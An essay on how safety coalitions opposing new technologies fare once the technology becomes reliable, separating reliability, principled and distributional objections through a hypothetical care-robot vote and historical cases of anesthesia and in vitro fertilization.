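# What happens to safety coalitions once the technology becomes reliable

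## Reliability objections, principled objections and the coalitions that join them

A safety coalition is a set of people and groups who back the same restriction on a technology in the name of safety, whatever their own reasons. Such agreement is common in politics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of protecting endangered species. People can vote for the same law because they think they have obligations to species or to nature as such, because they care about ecological stability, or because they hope an obscure species will one day yield a medicine. If chemists learned to make every medicine that a wild species could supply, supporters who cared about medicines would lose their reason for the law, while those who felt an obligation to nature would still have theirs.

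Coalitions against new technologies face this sort of test regularly, because engineers keep improving the technologies. Anesthesia, in vitro fertilization, recombinant DNA, human cloning, self-driving cars, facial recognition and autonomous weapons all drew some opponents who expected the technology to fail and others who would have objected even if it worked. People often say that such fears fade once the technology works. That may be true of only some members of a coalition, so it helps to separate their objections first.

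### Would you still object if it worked?

A hypothetical town is deciding whether to ban care robots, which lift and wash old people in nursing homes and keep them company.

One resident has heard that the robots drop people. This is a reliability objection: the technology fails too often or does too much harm, and better performance would answer the complaint. Another resident thinks it wrong to leave a dying person in the care of a machine. This is a principled objection, which would stand even if the robot worked perfectly. A nurse at the home expects to lose her job and notes that the owner never asked the staff. This is a distributional objection, which concerns who gains, who loses or who decides. Better performance does not answer it and may strengthen it, since a robot that never drops anyone can replace more nurses.

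Asking "would you still object if it worked?" separates the resident worried about falls from the other two. (The bioethicist Leon Kass made much the same distinction in the debate over in vitro fertilization.) Asking what terms they would accept separates the nurse from the resident who objects on principle. The nurse might stop objecting if the owner guaranteed the nurses' jobs and gave them a vote, but that resident would not.

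In practice, many people hold two or three objections at once and mention the one that seems most likely to persuade. Some have never asked themselves whether they would still object if the technology worked, and survey researchers can learn something by asking them. "Worked" also needs a definition, because a robot that lifts people flawlessly may still leave them lonely, and loneliness could count as a performance failure or as part of the principled objection.

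A conditional opponent is someone who would stop objecting if a stated condition were met, usually proof of safety. A moratorium, a ban that lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met, can write that position into law. A conditional opponent who drops the objection once the condition is met is being consistent, though allies may call it a betrayal and the manufacturer may call it a climbdown. A resident who said "not until it is safe" and still objects after the robot has become safe should give the town another reason.

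### Agreement without a shared theory

Supporters of the species law have what Sunstein (1995) calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper principle. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* describes how participants in legal disputes do this. They offer no explanation more abstract than the case requires, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

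For example, the members of the United States Sentencing Commission agreed on sentencing guidelines without agreeing on what punishment was for, according to Stephen Breyer, who was one of them. Some people urged the seven commissioners to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners ranked them differently. Others urged sentences chosen to deter, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

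Members of a safety coalition make a similar bargain. The resident who objects to care robots on principle can sign a petition about injury rates without conceding anything about the dignity of the dying, and the conditional opponents can sign it without accepting a view of dignity they may find strange. Defeat is also easier to bear. Sunstein's losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has rejected their deepest convictions. Sunstein was mainly describing judges, though, who are short of time and lack a democratic mandate for grand theory. Legislators and campaigners are free to argue from principle, so opponents of care robots who keep quiet about it do so by choice.

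Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy researchers, some of whom worry about present harms and others about more distant ones. They also described two weaknesses of such agreements. Because the parties don't examine their differences, they may not know the conditions under which the agreement holds, and it can break down suddenly over a question nobody had raised. An early agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. In the nursing-home case, the unraised question is what everyone will do once the robot stops dropping people, and a coalition that never discusses it can look stable until then.

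### Which alliances last

Political scientists have studied the durability of alliances more directly. In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework, a way of explaining how policy on a subject changes over a decade or more. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe its picture of political belief, which has three levels:

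- Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as a view of what the young owe to the old.
- Policy core beliefs apply to one field of policy: how serious the problems in nursing homes are, what causes them, and whose welfare should come first.
- Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern means, for instance whether the town should use a ban, a licence or a limit on injuries.

An advocacy coalition, in the strict sense, is a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions to a significant degree. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that when those beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents will stay fairly stable for about a decade. It also predicts that people will give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in the policy core.

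Much then depends on whether opponents hold a ban as a policy core belief or as a secondary belief about means, and members of the same coalition can differ on this. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, a study of fracking in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) count environmental compatibility, citizens' security and economic efficiency among the possible policy core beliefs. They class "moratorium" and "ban" as secondary, along with rules on air and water quality. By that classification, a safety coalition is an alliance over means. This describes conditional opponents well, since they can give up the ban, but it describes principled opponents poorly, since for them the ban is close to being the belief itself. In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh,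 Gronow and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about nuclear power, which can be one more instrument for cutting emissions but in many countries is so controversial and value-laden that it is closer to the policy core.

A coalition of convenience is an alliance between actors with different beliefs and goals, and Satoh and colleagues expect such coalitions to be short-lived. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025), an American charitable foundation, describes them as partnerships that disband once they achieve their immediate objective, though some gain cohesion and become stable coalitions. Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Only Changing Policy?*, report a similar pattern from research on lobbying, where partners gather around one pending decision and routinely separate after officials make it. These accounts attribute the breakup to the end of the decision, but a safety coalition may also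 break up because the danger has passed, even while the ban is still in force and half the members still want it.

Weible and Nohrstedt report that studies of coalition membership over time have found both stability and defection. In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) suggested that the results conflict because few researchers had systematically followed coalitions over time and most had not separated disputes over fundamental interests from disputes over secondary ones. They took up both problems in a study of automotive pollution control from 1963 to 1989. National institutions also seem to affect who works with whom. In data on climate policy from nine countries, Satoh and colleagues found that actors stuck more closely to like-minded partners where a bare majority can govern, and worked more with actors who held different beliefs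 where major decisions need broad consent. This finding doesn't show how long those partnerships last.

New technologies are a hard case for the framework. Ingold and colleagues point out that when an issue has only just reached the political agenda, people's beliefs about it are fluid and fragmented, and that the few existing studies of such issues failed to confirm some of the framework's key assumptions. Allies may come together because they share an opponent. Over time, participants learn about the subject, and their beliefs become more coherent and closer to those of their allies. So a conditional opponent who spends five years campaigning beside people with a principled objection may come to share it, though whether many do is an empirical question.

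### Why safety becomes the common language

The town's opponents could have campaigned on dignity or on nurses' jobs. There are reasons to expect them to settle on falls.

An inspector can count falls and compare injuries per thousand lifts by robots and by nurses, and a sceptical councillor can check the arithmetic. One of the framework's hypotheses, as Weible and Nohrstedt state it, is that people in opposing camps learn from each other more readily where accepted quantitative data and theory exist. Another is that they learn more readily about problems in natural systems than in social ones, partly because controlled experiments are easier. Tests of learning across camps have given mixed results, so numbers on falls may or may not persuade a supporter of the robots, but people who object on grounds of dignity have no such numbers to show.

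Regulators also have authority over safety. A health inspector can close a nursing home because residents are getting hurt, but usually can't close one whose care is undignified but injures nobody. The wording of statutes helps explain this. Sunstein observes that legislators who disagreed about much else have often created large regulatory agencies by agreeing on general phrases, such as "a margin of safety", and leaving others to work out what the phrases require. Anyone who later wants the agency to act has to argue in those terms, so they have to restate a moral objection as a risk before an official can act on it.

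People can agree about safety without sharing a morality. Nearly everyone objects to a robot dropping an elderly person, whatever else they believe. The political scientist Maarten Hajer's theory of discourse coalitions fits this case. In Wesche and Hendriks's summary, such a coalition is held together by a shared understanding of the problem and the storylines that grow up around it. "The robots are not safe" is a storyline that people can repeat together for years while meaning different things by "safe". None of these scholars set out to explain the appeal of safety arguments in particular, so this explanation is an inference from their work, though a fairly natural one.

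The drawback is plain enough. An objection that an inspector can measure is an objection that an engineer can meet.

### A vote on care robots

Suppose the town has 100 voters and 60 of them back the ban. Of these, 40 oppose the robots only until they see proof of safety, and 20 object on principle. The other 40 voters oppose the ban throughout. Then a long trial shows that the robots injure fewer people than nurses do, and everybody believes the result.

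| | Conditional opponents who back the ban | Principled opponents who back the ban | Total for | Total against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| After it, if all 40 change sides | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| After it, if 15 of the 40 find a new reason to object | 15 | 20 | 35 | 65 |

Once the technology is reliable, support for the ban falls from 60 voters in 100 to 20, although no voter has changed their values. If 15 of the 40 conditional opponents find another reason to support the ban, such as protecting nurses' jobs, support recovers to 35 and the ban still loses. To keep a bare majority of 51, the campaign would need new reasons for 31 of the 40.

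The mix of principled and conditional opponents matters more than their total. In a second town with the same 60 votes for a ban, 40 from principled opponents and 20 from conditional ones, the trial would leave 40 votes for the ban instead of 20, and the campaign would need to win back only 11 people. Before the trial, a poll on whether people supported the ban would have shown 60 percent support in both towns.

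The motives of the 15 voters are the hardest to determine. Some may have honestly changed their minds because of something they learned during the campaign. Others may have cared about the nurses all along and talked about falls because people would listen to that argument. They vote the same way in either case, but the ban now rests on a different argument, and leaflets about injuries no longer reflect the views of anyone who supports it.

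The arithmetic leaves a lot out. Proof of safety comes gradually, some people never believe it, and a few of the 40 voters who were always against the ban might take up the nurses' cause. The ban also stays in force after its support falls to 20 votes, unless somebody repeals it.

### When an objection counts as solved, and as surviving

A reliability objection is solved when the body or public that raised it accepts that the risk is no greater than that of the ordinary alternative. For care robots, that alternative is a nurse. Nurses also sometimes drop people, so a robot can meet the standard even if it causes some injuries. The manufacturer's word is not enough to solve an objection, because whoever raised it has to be convinced, whether that is a health inspector reviewing the evidence or the wider public. This can take years after engineers consider the matter closed.

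An objection survives if, once the technology is reliable, it still has at least one of three things: organised defenders, public support or legal force. Organised defenders are groups with members, money or staff that keep making the case. Polls can measure public support, ideally with questions that tell people to assume the technology works. Legal force can come from a statute, a treaty, a court ruling or a regulator's rule. Weible and Nohrstedt's list of coalition resources includes close counterparts to all three: "mobilizable troops", public opinion and the formal legal authority to make decisions.

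An objection's public support, organisation and legal force often differ. The 20 principled voters might run a disciplined association that fills every council meeting, giving the objection strong defenders despite weak public support. The ban might stay on the books because repeal takes two-thirds of the council, or because no councillor wants to spend a week on it, in which case the law is weak evidence of what anyone in the town believes. Or the council might repeal the ban at once while 35 voters still dislike the robots but have no organisation to represent them.

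## Anesthesia in surgery and childbirth

Anesthesia is the use of drugs to stop a person from feeling pain. Before the 1840s surgeons operated on people who were awake, or at best dulled by opium or alcohol. In the autumn of 1846 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston announced that patients who breathed ether vapor felt nothing during surgery. James Young Simpson, professor of midwifery at the University of Edinburgh, gave ether to a woman in labor in January 1847. That November he switched to chloroform, which took effect faster and smelled less unpleasant.

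Surgeons accepted anesthesia quickly. By November 1849, an American reviewer of Simpson's work supposed in *Anæsthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform in Surgery and Midwifery* that opposition to its use in surgery was now slight, while many eminent doctors still rejected it in childbirth. Doctors used the same drugs in both settings, so danger alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Death, healing and the uses of pain

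Death was the most obvious fear. The *Medical Examiner*, a Philadelphia journal, had doubted from the start that anyone could alter the nervous system so deeply without "imminent danger". Its March 1848 editorial, *Anæsthesia*, admitted that after so many successful cases the dangers seemed "far less than we apprehended".

The same editors had also objected to the promoters' attempt to hide ether under another name and patent its use, and had refused to have anything to do with it on those terms. This objection was distributional, so a safer drug under the same patent would not have satisfied them. The objection ended when the secrecy did.

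Other doctors thought that pain did some good. To refute them, Simpson collected their statements in *Anaesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, etc* (1849). Bransby Cooper, a surgeon at Guy's Hospital in London, believed that pain prepared injured parts to heal. Nunn, a surgeon in Colchester, called it "the natural incentive to reparative action". The French physiologist Magendie told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that pain was always useful and that suffering was trivial.

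If Cooper and Nunn were right, patients who felt nothing should have recovered more slowly or died more often. The 1849 review reprinted hospital figures that Simpson had gathered on amputations of the thigh, leg and arm. Of 302 patients who had anesthesia, 71 died, or 24 percent. In an earlier collection from British hospitals, 183 of 618 patients died without anesthesia, or 30 percent. This is weak evidence that anesthesia saved lives, because death rates without it ranged from 30 percent in that collection to 56 percent in Paris, a much wider gap than the one Simpson credited to ether. It is stronger evidence against Cooper and Nunn, whose theory gave no reason to expect fewer deaths.

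In *Result of the Use of Chloroform in 9000 Cases at Bartholomew's Hospital* (1851), the London surgeon Frederic Skey separated the moral objections to anesthesia from the medical ones more clearly than most. He described the moral argument as the claim that sensation is natural, people are born to suffer, and anyone who suspends sensation defies nature. He replied that this counted equally against opium for nerve pain, so nobody who accepted it could say which suffering a doctor may relieve. He thought the medical arguments had "a somewhat better foundation". Large doses could produce symptoms like those of a stroke, and some patients had headaches and dizziness for days.

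In response, Skey cited more than 9,000 uses of chloroform at his hospital. He reported that the staff had seen no danger during operations and no slower recovery afterwards. Even with no deaths in 9,000 cases, modern statistics would allow a true death rate as high as about one in 3,000, and the count depends on how well the hospital tracked patients who died later. But 9,000 was a large number of cases for 1851, and the record was directly relevant to fears about sudden death and slow healing. He had to answer the moral argument with reasoning because case counts could not refute it.

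### Condie's condition

In March 1852, Philadelphia doctors debated anesthesia at a special meeting, which a journal reported under the title *Philadelphia County Medical Society*. Dr. Condie opened by saying he was "entirely opposed" to giving anesthetics only to prevent or soothe pain.

Condie cared about pain and accepted dangerous remedies for dangerous diseases, but he argued that a physician, whose chief duty is to protect life and health, may not risk a life only to relieve pain. He reasoned that insensibility makes neither surgery nor childbirth any safer, so pain relief is its only benefit. The use of anesthetics for that purpose must therefore rest on their "entire and invariable safety", and chloroform had already killed people. His claim that insensibility did not make surgery safer was open to challenge, since Simpson had been publishing his amputation figures for years.

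Condie's opposition appeared conditional, but hardly any useful drug could have met his condition. Opium also killed people, yet Condie defended it because it treated disease. His standard of proof therefore depended on a moral judgment about how much pain relief was worth. A doctor who thought that escape from agony justified a small risk could accept all of Condie's facts about chloroform and still use it. Even perfect safety would not have settled everything for Condie, because he could imagine cases in which a patient's pain gave the surgeon a useful warning.

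Dr. Parrish, who had reviewed the evidence for the city's College of Physicians, came to the opposite conclusion. Doctors had used ether for over five years and chloroform for over four. Parrish counted eighteen deaths after chloroform and could not find one that he would confidently blame on ether. He said this was a reason to prefer ether and to keep chloroform for urgent cases when no ether was at hand. He also pointed out that Condie's reasoning would condemn morphia, laudanum and brandy.

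Two former opponents at the meeting had changed their minds. Evans had opposed the drugs on theoretical grounds, based on how they acted on the nerves, until a colleague invited him to watch operations at the University. Wiltbank had feared that anesthetics would cause tearing, bleeding and convulsions in childbirth. Other doctors' reports and the "urgent solicitations of his patients" persuaded him to try them, and he decided he had exaggerated the dangers. Both men's objections were about reliability, and they gave way to experience, as such objections ordinarily do. But Wiltbank still would not use anesthesia in most labors.

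### Meigs and the natural pain of labor

Charles Meigs, a professor of midwifery in Philadelphia, made the fullest case against anesthesia in childbirth. He considered the pain of normal labor "physiological", meaning part of a healthy process rather than a sign of something wrong. The *Medical Examiner* thought this distinction very important. In the editorial conceding that the danger was smaller than it had feared, the journal admitted that its "prepossessions, at least" lay with Meigs. Its objection on principle remained as strong, although its concern about reliability had weakened.

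Meigs objected to both the danger of anesthesia and its purpose. Simpson quoted his arguments at length in an open reply, *On the Use of Anæsthetics in Midwifery* (1849). Meigs wrote that if one woman in a thousand died, he would put on sackcloth and ashes for the rest of his life. He saw no sufficient motive for taking that risk in "a questionable attempt to abrogate one of the general conditions of man". A low enough death rate, which Skey's figures suggested, would answer the first objection but not the second.

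He also argued that doctors could use a woman's pain to guide where they placed the forceps, the metal tongs used to draw out a baby. Meigs considered her answer to the question "Does it hurt you?" worth a thousand rules. Simpson looked in the textbook that Meigs had published a few years earlier and found no mention of this guide. He concluded that Meigs had thought of it only after anesthesia appeared. Simpson was hardly neutral, but if he was right, Meigs was using a practical argument to defend a conviction he already held.

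Simpson compared the risk of chloroform with that of the railway. If a train from Philadelphia to Baltimore occasionally killed a passenger, he argued, nobody would conclude that everyone should walk, even though walking and the fatigue it causes are natural. He also denied that labor pain was healthy. In figures from a Dublin hospital, about one woman in 320 died after a labor of up to two hours, compared with one in six after more than thirty-six hours. Simpson attributed the difference to pain, but labors are often long because something else has gone wrong, so the figures prove much less than he claimed.

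Meigs sent the reply to the press himself, with a courteous note saying that he had still never given chloroform in his obstetric practice and had not met a case that seemed to require it. He said he might use it if he ever had to turn a badly placed baby in the womb. Like Condie, he would accept the drug only as a treatment, not for comfort.

### Did the churches resist?

Many later accounts say that religious people fought anesthesia in childbirth because of Genesis, where God tells Eve that she will bring forth children in sorrow. Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, called the religious opposition "no more than a myth of historiography". He found almost no evidence of it from the time. In his account, opponents wanted to keep pain mainly because they thought that patients needed it to survive or that doctors needed it for diagnosis. On this view, Simpson's pamphlet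 of December 1847 defended anesthesia against religious objections that never came.

In his pamphlet, Simpson argued from the believers' own premises. The passage of Genesis that condemned Eve to bear children in sorrow also condemned Adam to eat bread in the sweat of his face, yet farmers used oxen and steam engines without sin. Simpson argued that the Hebrew word translated as "sorrow" meant toil, and that chloroform removed the pain of childbirth but not the toil of the womb. He also pointed out that God had put Adam into a deep sleep before taking out his rib.

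Some evidence suggests that Simpson was answering real people. In July 1847, months before the pamphlet, a doctor named Pickford wrote in an Edinburgh medical journal that those who gave ether in childbirth were forgetting the words of Genesis. A teacher of midwifery in Dublin told Simpson that people there strongly opposed averting the ordinary pain "which the Almighty has seen fit" to allot to labor. The Liverpool surgeon Bainbrigge reported in *Remarks on Chloroform in Alleviating Human Suffering* (1848) that he met religious objections almost daily. He wrote that they came mostly from women, and that doctors who hesitated were mainly worried about danger. In America, Eve also thought the scriptural argument worth rebutting in *Letter from Professor J. A. Eve to the Editor* (1848).

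One minister called chloroform "a decoy of Satan". But another told Simpson that he had just reassured a woman who felt guilty about having taken it, and clergymen of several churches wrote to approve of the pamphlet. Simpson said that only a few ministers had joined the outcry. In July 1848 he wrote that he no longer met religious objections in Edinburgh, though a colleague in London still did.

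Most of these witnesses were promoting chloroform and had a motive to make the other side look superstitious. But a pregnant woman's scruples would rarely have appeared in print, so a historian searching publications could easily miss them. Farr's finding is strong evidence against a public campaign but much weaker evidence against private doubts.

A casebook from Edinburgh's maternity hospital helps get around this problem because it records what doctors did. They gave anesthesia in childbirth significantly more often in the eleven months after the pamphlet than in the eleven months before, as one would expect if religious doubts had been holding women back. But chloroform had arrived about six weeks before the pamphlet, so doctors had a more convenient drug for nearly all of the second period. The first period also began around the time Simpson first tried ether in labor, when low use would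 be expected. The casebook also doesn't show what the patients believed or whether they had heard of the pamphlet.

Most likely, private religious scruples were common enough for a busy surgeon to notice, they faded fairly fast in Edinburgh, and no church organised resistance. The story that Simpson had defeated critics who cited scripture was already circulating by 1879. *Religion and Chloroform* reported that a Dr. Richardson told it to a Sunday audience in London that year.

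### Patients went on dying

John Snow, a London physician now better known for his work on cholera, studied how chloroform killed by making dogs, cats and rabbits breathe it at different strengths. He described the results in *The Cause and Prevention of Death from Chloroform* (1852). In air with 3 to 5 percent vapor, the animals took ten to fifteen minutes to die. Their breathing stopped first, their hearts kept beating for a minute or so, and a few animals gasped and revived. At 8 percent or more, they died suddenly, and breathing and heartbeat stopped together. A patient who inhaled too strong a vapor might therefore die before the doctor saw any warning signs.

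This made the usual method look dangerous. Simpson advised doctors to pour chloroform on a folded handkerchief and give it as fast and as strong as possible, but nobody could tell how much vapor the patient was getting. In *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851), Snow listed the known deaths, beginning with Hannah Greener, a girl of fifteen who died near Newcastle in January 1848 during an operation on a toenail. In the first eleven cases, the chloroform came from a cloth eight times and from an inhaler twice, and no medical person gave it in either inhaler case. The count suggests that cloths were more dangerous, but if most doctors used handkerchiefs, most deaths would follow their use anyway. By 1856 Snow blamed every accident on vapor that was too strong. He wanted patients to start with at least 95 percent air, according to *Prevention of Death by Chloroform*.

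Patients continued to die from chloroform. The Boston surgeon Warren, in *More Deaths from Chloroform* (1850), knew of at least eighteen deaths. Snow later studied fifty. Gibbons, in *Death from Chloroform* (1869), brought the total on record to 188, including 24 in 1868, the most for any year. No one knew how many people had taken chloroform, so the death rate is unknown, and wider use or fuller reporting could account for the rise. The counts do show that doctors had not solved the problem two decades after most surgeons had accepted anesthesia.

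Doctors knew that chloroform was dangerous. In October 1858 the *Lancet* described growing unease about the drug inside and outside the profession. The American journal that reprinted the article as *Anaesthetics* (1859) noted that the surgeon Erichsen used chloroform as he would take an express train, accepting the danger of the extra speed. Its editors asked why anyone would accept that danger when ether worked as well and was safe. Warren had written in 1850 that many practitioners were giving up chloroform for that reason.

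Chloroform probably met the test of being no riskier than the ordinary alternative in amputations, because they killed so many people. But three of the first eleven deaths on Snow's list came with toenail operations and three with tooth extractions, where going without chloroform meant a few terrible minutes but very little risk of death. Patients and doctors used it anyway, so in minor surgery acceptance came before safety, as it did with some later technologies. They had decided that relief from pain was worth a small chance of dying, a judgment Condie had refused to make.

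### Natural childbirth

In April 1853 Snow gave chloroform to Queen Victoria for the birth of her eighth child. He used lighter doses than Simpson and started later in labor, and several leading London obstetricians who had opposed the practice came to accept it. Farr puts the whole period of opposition at under fifteen years, which fits the debate in the journals better than it fits bedside practice. In Wisconsin, Dodson's *Obstetric Anæsthesia* (1888) complained that after four decades anesthetics in labor were still "the exception rather than the rule". *The Miracle of Anæsthesia*, a medical thesis, blamed much of this low use on Meigs's lectures and textbooks. Many women also gave birth with no doctor present, so low use is poor evidence of how many people objected.

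According to O&G Magazine's *Making headlines*, some feminists around 1900 were demanding more pain relief, along with respectful care and the right to a hospital birth. The natural childbirth movement came a generation later. In *Natural Childbirth* (1933), the English obstetrician Grantly Dick-Read argued that fear makes women tense and that tension causes much of the pain of labor, so instruction and relaxation could do much of what drugs did. In the 1950s the French obstetrician Fernand Lamaze taught breathing exercises based on methods he had seen in the Soviet Union. In the following decades campaigners also complained about hospitals, where staff often drugged women routinely and made decisions without asking them. By 1992 the controversy over natural childbirth was part of the standard history, as in Whitfield's *A short history of Obstetric Anaesthesia*.

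The usual drug treatment is now the epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body and leaves the woman awake. Few people want to forbid it. In 2018 the World Health Organization recommended epidurals for healthy women who ask for pain relief, and relaxation and massage for those who prefer them. The dispute today is mostly about whether hospitals interfere too readily and whether women get a real choice. There are now safety arguments on both sides. Critics of epidurals point to side effects such as a longer labor. A 2015 official inquiry into deaths at an English maternity unit criticised midwives there for pursuing normal birth whatever the consequences.

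Modern campaigners still hold, almost unchanged, Meigs's premise that labor is a healthy process and doctors should not meddle with it without good cause. Much of the rest has changed. Meigs thought the pain itself was beneficial, whereas Dick-Read and Lamaze promised women less of it. Meigs also refused chloroform to patients who asked for it, while modern campaigners want the woman's own wishes to prevail, so a large part of their case is distributional. The complaints about side effects are reliability objections, which a better epidural would answer. It would not answer the principled view, held by some women and midwives, that birth without drugs is worth having even when the drugs are harmless.

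This seems to be a new objection built on an old premise rather than a survival of Meigs's objection. Similar ideas about nature can occur to people independently, and Dick-Read was writing more than eighty years after Meigs. The modern objection has organised defenders and considerable public sympathy, but almost no legal force against pain relief, since in most countries only the woman herself has the legal right to decline an epidural.

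## In vitro fertilization after the first healthy babies

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a treatment for infertility in which doctors take eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilize them with sperm in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in her womb a few days later. Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge, met Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, in 1968, and they developed the treatment together. On July 25, 1978, their patient Lesley Brown gave birth to the first baby conceived this way, a healthy girl named Louise. More than a million others followed over the next 25 years, according to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*.

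A leading argument against IVF in the 1970s was that a child conceived this way, such as Louise Brown, could not consent to the risks. A surgical patient in 1850, by contrast, could hear about the deaths from chloroform and refuse it.

### Experiments on the unborn

Leon Kass, an American physician and biochemist who later campaigned against human cloning, summarized his argument in the title of a 1971 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*: "Babies by Means of In Vitro Fertilization: Unethical Experiments on the Unborn?" Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, made a similar case in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1972.

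Nobody knew whether handling eggs and embryos would damage the children. Researchers could study animals first, but they could find out only by producing children and watching them grow up. Doctors may give a sick child a risky drug because it might help that child, but a child who does not exist yet has no illness to treat. In IVF, the parents would get the benefit and the child would bear a risk it had not agreed to. Ramsey concluded that IVF was unethical experimentation on possible future people and called for an absolute prohibition.

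One reply is that no child consents to conception by any method. Another is that a child damaged by IVF would not otherwise exist, so it is hard to say the procedure left the child worse off. American judges had used similar reasoning to reject suits by people who complained of being born illegitimate or poor. Ramsey agreed with those judges but thought IVF was different, because identifiable people had known of the danger and acted before there was any child. He wanted state legislatures to allow suits against those people, partly in the hope of stopping IVF.

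Much of the early debate survives in an appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers written for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In one paper, the ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked twelve issues by how often writers on IVF had raised them. Risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and whether artificial reproduction was unnatural ninth. Walters called the ranking impressionistic and noted that a few prolific authors had done much to set the agenda. Still, writers had clearly come to argue in terms of safety, even when they worried more about other issues.

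Doctors acted on the safety argument too. At Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York, Landrum Shettles combined eggs and sperm from Doris and John Del Zio. His department chief, Raymond Vande Wiele, destroyed the culture before Shettles could transfer anything. Vande Wiele said that any resulting child might have severe defects, that Shettles lacked the necessary skill and that the hospital's committee on human experimentation had not approved the attempt. The couple sued, and a trial court awarded Doris Del Zio $50,000 for emotional distress.

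### The Medical Research Council after two births

In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe applied to the Medical Research Council, then the main British funder of medical research, for long-term support. They hoped to relieve infertility and eventually to prevent the birth of children with certain inherited disorders, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*. The Council refused on ethical grounds and kept that policy for eight years, while private money funded the work.

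*Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), a study of the archives, found several reasons for the refusal. The Council's advisers feared fatal abnormalities and wanted experiments on primates first. They held IVF to a high safety standard because they saw it only as an experiment, not as a possible treatment. They also thought infertility mattered less than population control, saw problems with the clinical arrangements at Cambridge and disliked the applicants' high media profile.

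The fear of abnormalities was an objection about reliability, but the low priority given to infertility was closer to an objection about distribution. It concerned whose needs deserved the money, so the birth of a healthy baby did not resolve it. Edwards had already protested in *Nature* in 1971, in a passage quoted in *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, that comments about overpopulation were "highly unjust to such an underprivileged minority".

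After just two healthy births, the Council quickly became an enthusiastic supporter of IVF. Two births are almost no evidence of safety. Even if IVF had seriously damaged one child in three, there would have been a 44 percent chance that the first two were healthy. The primate experiments the advisers wanted had probably not been done either, since Kass noted in about 1978 that nobody had yet achieved IVF in monkeys.

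The births did prove that the method could work, which many scientists had doubted. After Edwards showed photographs of his embryos at a congress in 1974, an eminent Cambridge professor told a junior colleague, "they're all dead." After Louise Brown was born, IVF looked like a treatment, and the Council could judge it by the more lenient standard for medical treatments. This is an inference, but it explains the speed of the change better than the safety data do.

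The Council had therefore accepted the risk long before anyone could measure it. Large studies since then have found birth defects to be somewhat more common among IVF children than among other children, though twin births and the parents' own infertility account for at least some of the difference.

### Kass and "the wrong issues"

In the United States, regulations from 1975 required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any research on human IVF before the federal government could fund it. Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University had applied for money to fertilize human eggs and study the embryos without transferring them to a woman. The board asked Kass, among others, for advice.

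Kass replied that his view of IVF was still negative, "though less intensely so". He could not tell whether he now understood more or had grown callous. A colleague told him that his milder tone showed how people get used to their technological nightmares.

Kass had changed his mind about the risk to children. He now thought IVF was safe enough if its risks were no greater than those of ordinary procreation. He argued that a stricter rule would treat infertile couples unfairly, since society lets known carriers of genetic disease have children. It would also give bodily harm too much weight compared with the harm of a bad upbringing, and a couple who very much wanted a child might make up for a slightly higher risk with greater affection. Finally, he said that dwelling on safety made people worry about "the wrong issues". Everyone understood harm to a child, he wrote, while "very few worry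 about dehumanization of procreation or problems of lineage."

Kass had helped make safety the main argument against IVF, but he was now telling a government board that safety was not what made IVF distinctive. He also named the conditions under which the safety argument would no longer apply. He did not think doctors had met them yet, and he deferred to experts who thought there had been too few animal studies.

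Few of Kass's remaining objections applied to couples like the Browns. He thought IVF affirmed the family line when a married couple used their own egg and sperm. If some of their embryos died unused, he thought this resembled natural reproduction, in which more than half of all fertilized eggs are lost. But he objected to donated eggs, donated embryos and surrogate pregnancy because they would make it unclear who a child's parents were.

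He also objected to most experiments on embryos. He thought an early embryo was not fully a human being and had no right to life, but deserved respect for what it was and could become. He tested this view against two common reactions. People do not hold funerals after an early miscarriage, which suggests that they do not see the embryo as one of them, but they would recoil from eating embryos as a delicacy, which suggests that they see it as more than meat. He advised researchers to let unused embryos die and never to create any for research alone.

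Kass then asked what else the Board's reasons would justify. If it supported IVF because infertile people deserve treatment, the same reason would justify using surrogate mothers and, one day, growing a fetus entirely in a laboratory. Supporting IVF because it gives a married couple a child of their own would commit the Board to much less. His point was that a reason, once accepted, applies to every case it fits, and he insisted that he was not mainly predicting that one practice would lead to another. A perfect safety record would not have weakened this argument, and might have strengthened it by removing the most obvious reason to stop.

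Despite all this, Kass opposed a ban, which he thought would be unenforceable and set a dangerous precedent for science. He also opposed government funding. At $5,000 to $10,000 per successful pregnancy, he estimated, treating the 500,000 American women who had no other hope of conceiving because of blocked tubes would cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion. He would have spent the money on prevention, since gonorrhea caused at least a third of such blockages and had no vaccine. He also thought it wrong to tax people for research they considered cruel or murderous.

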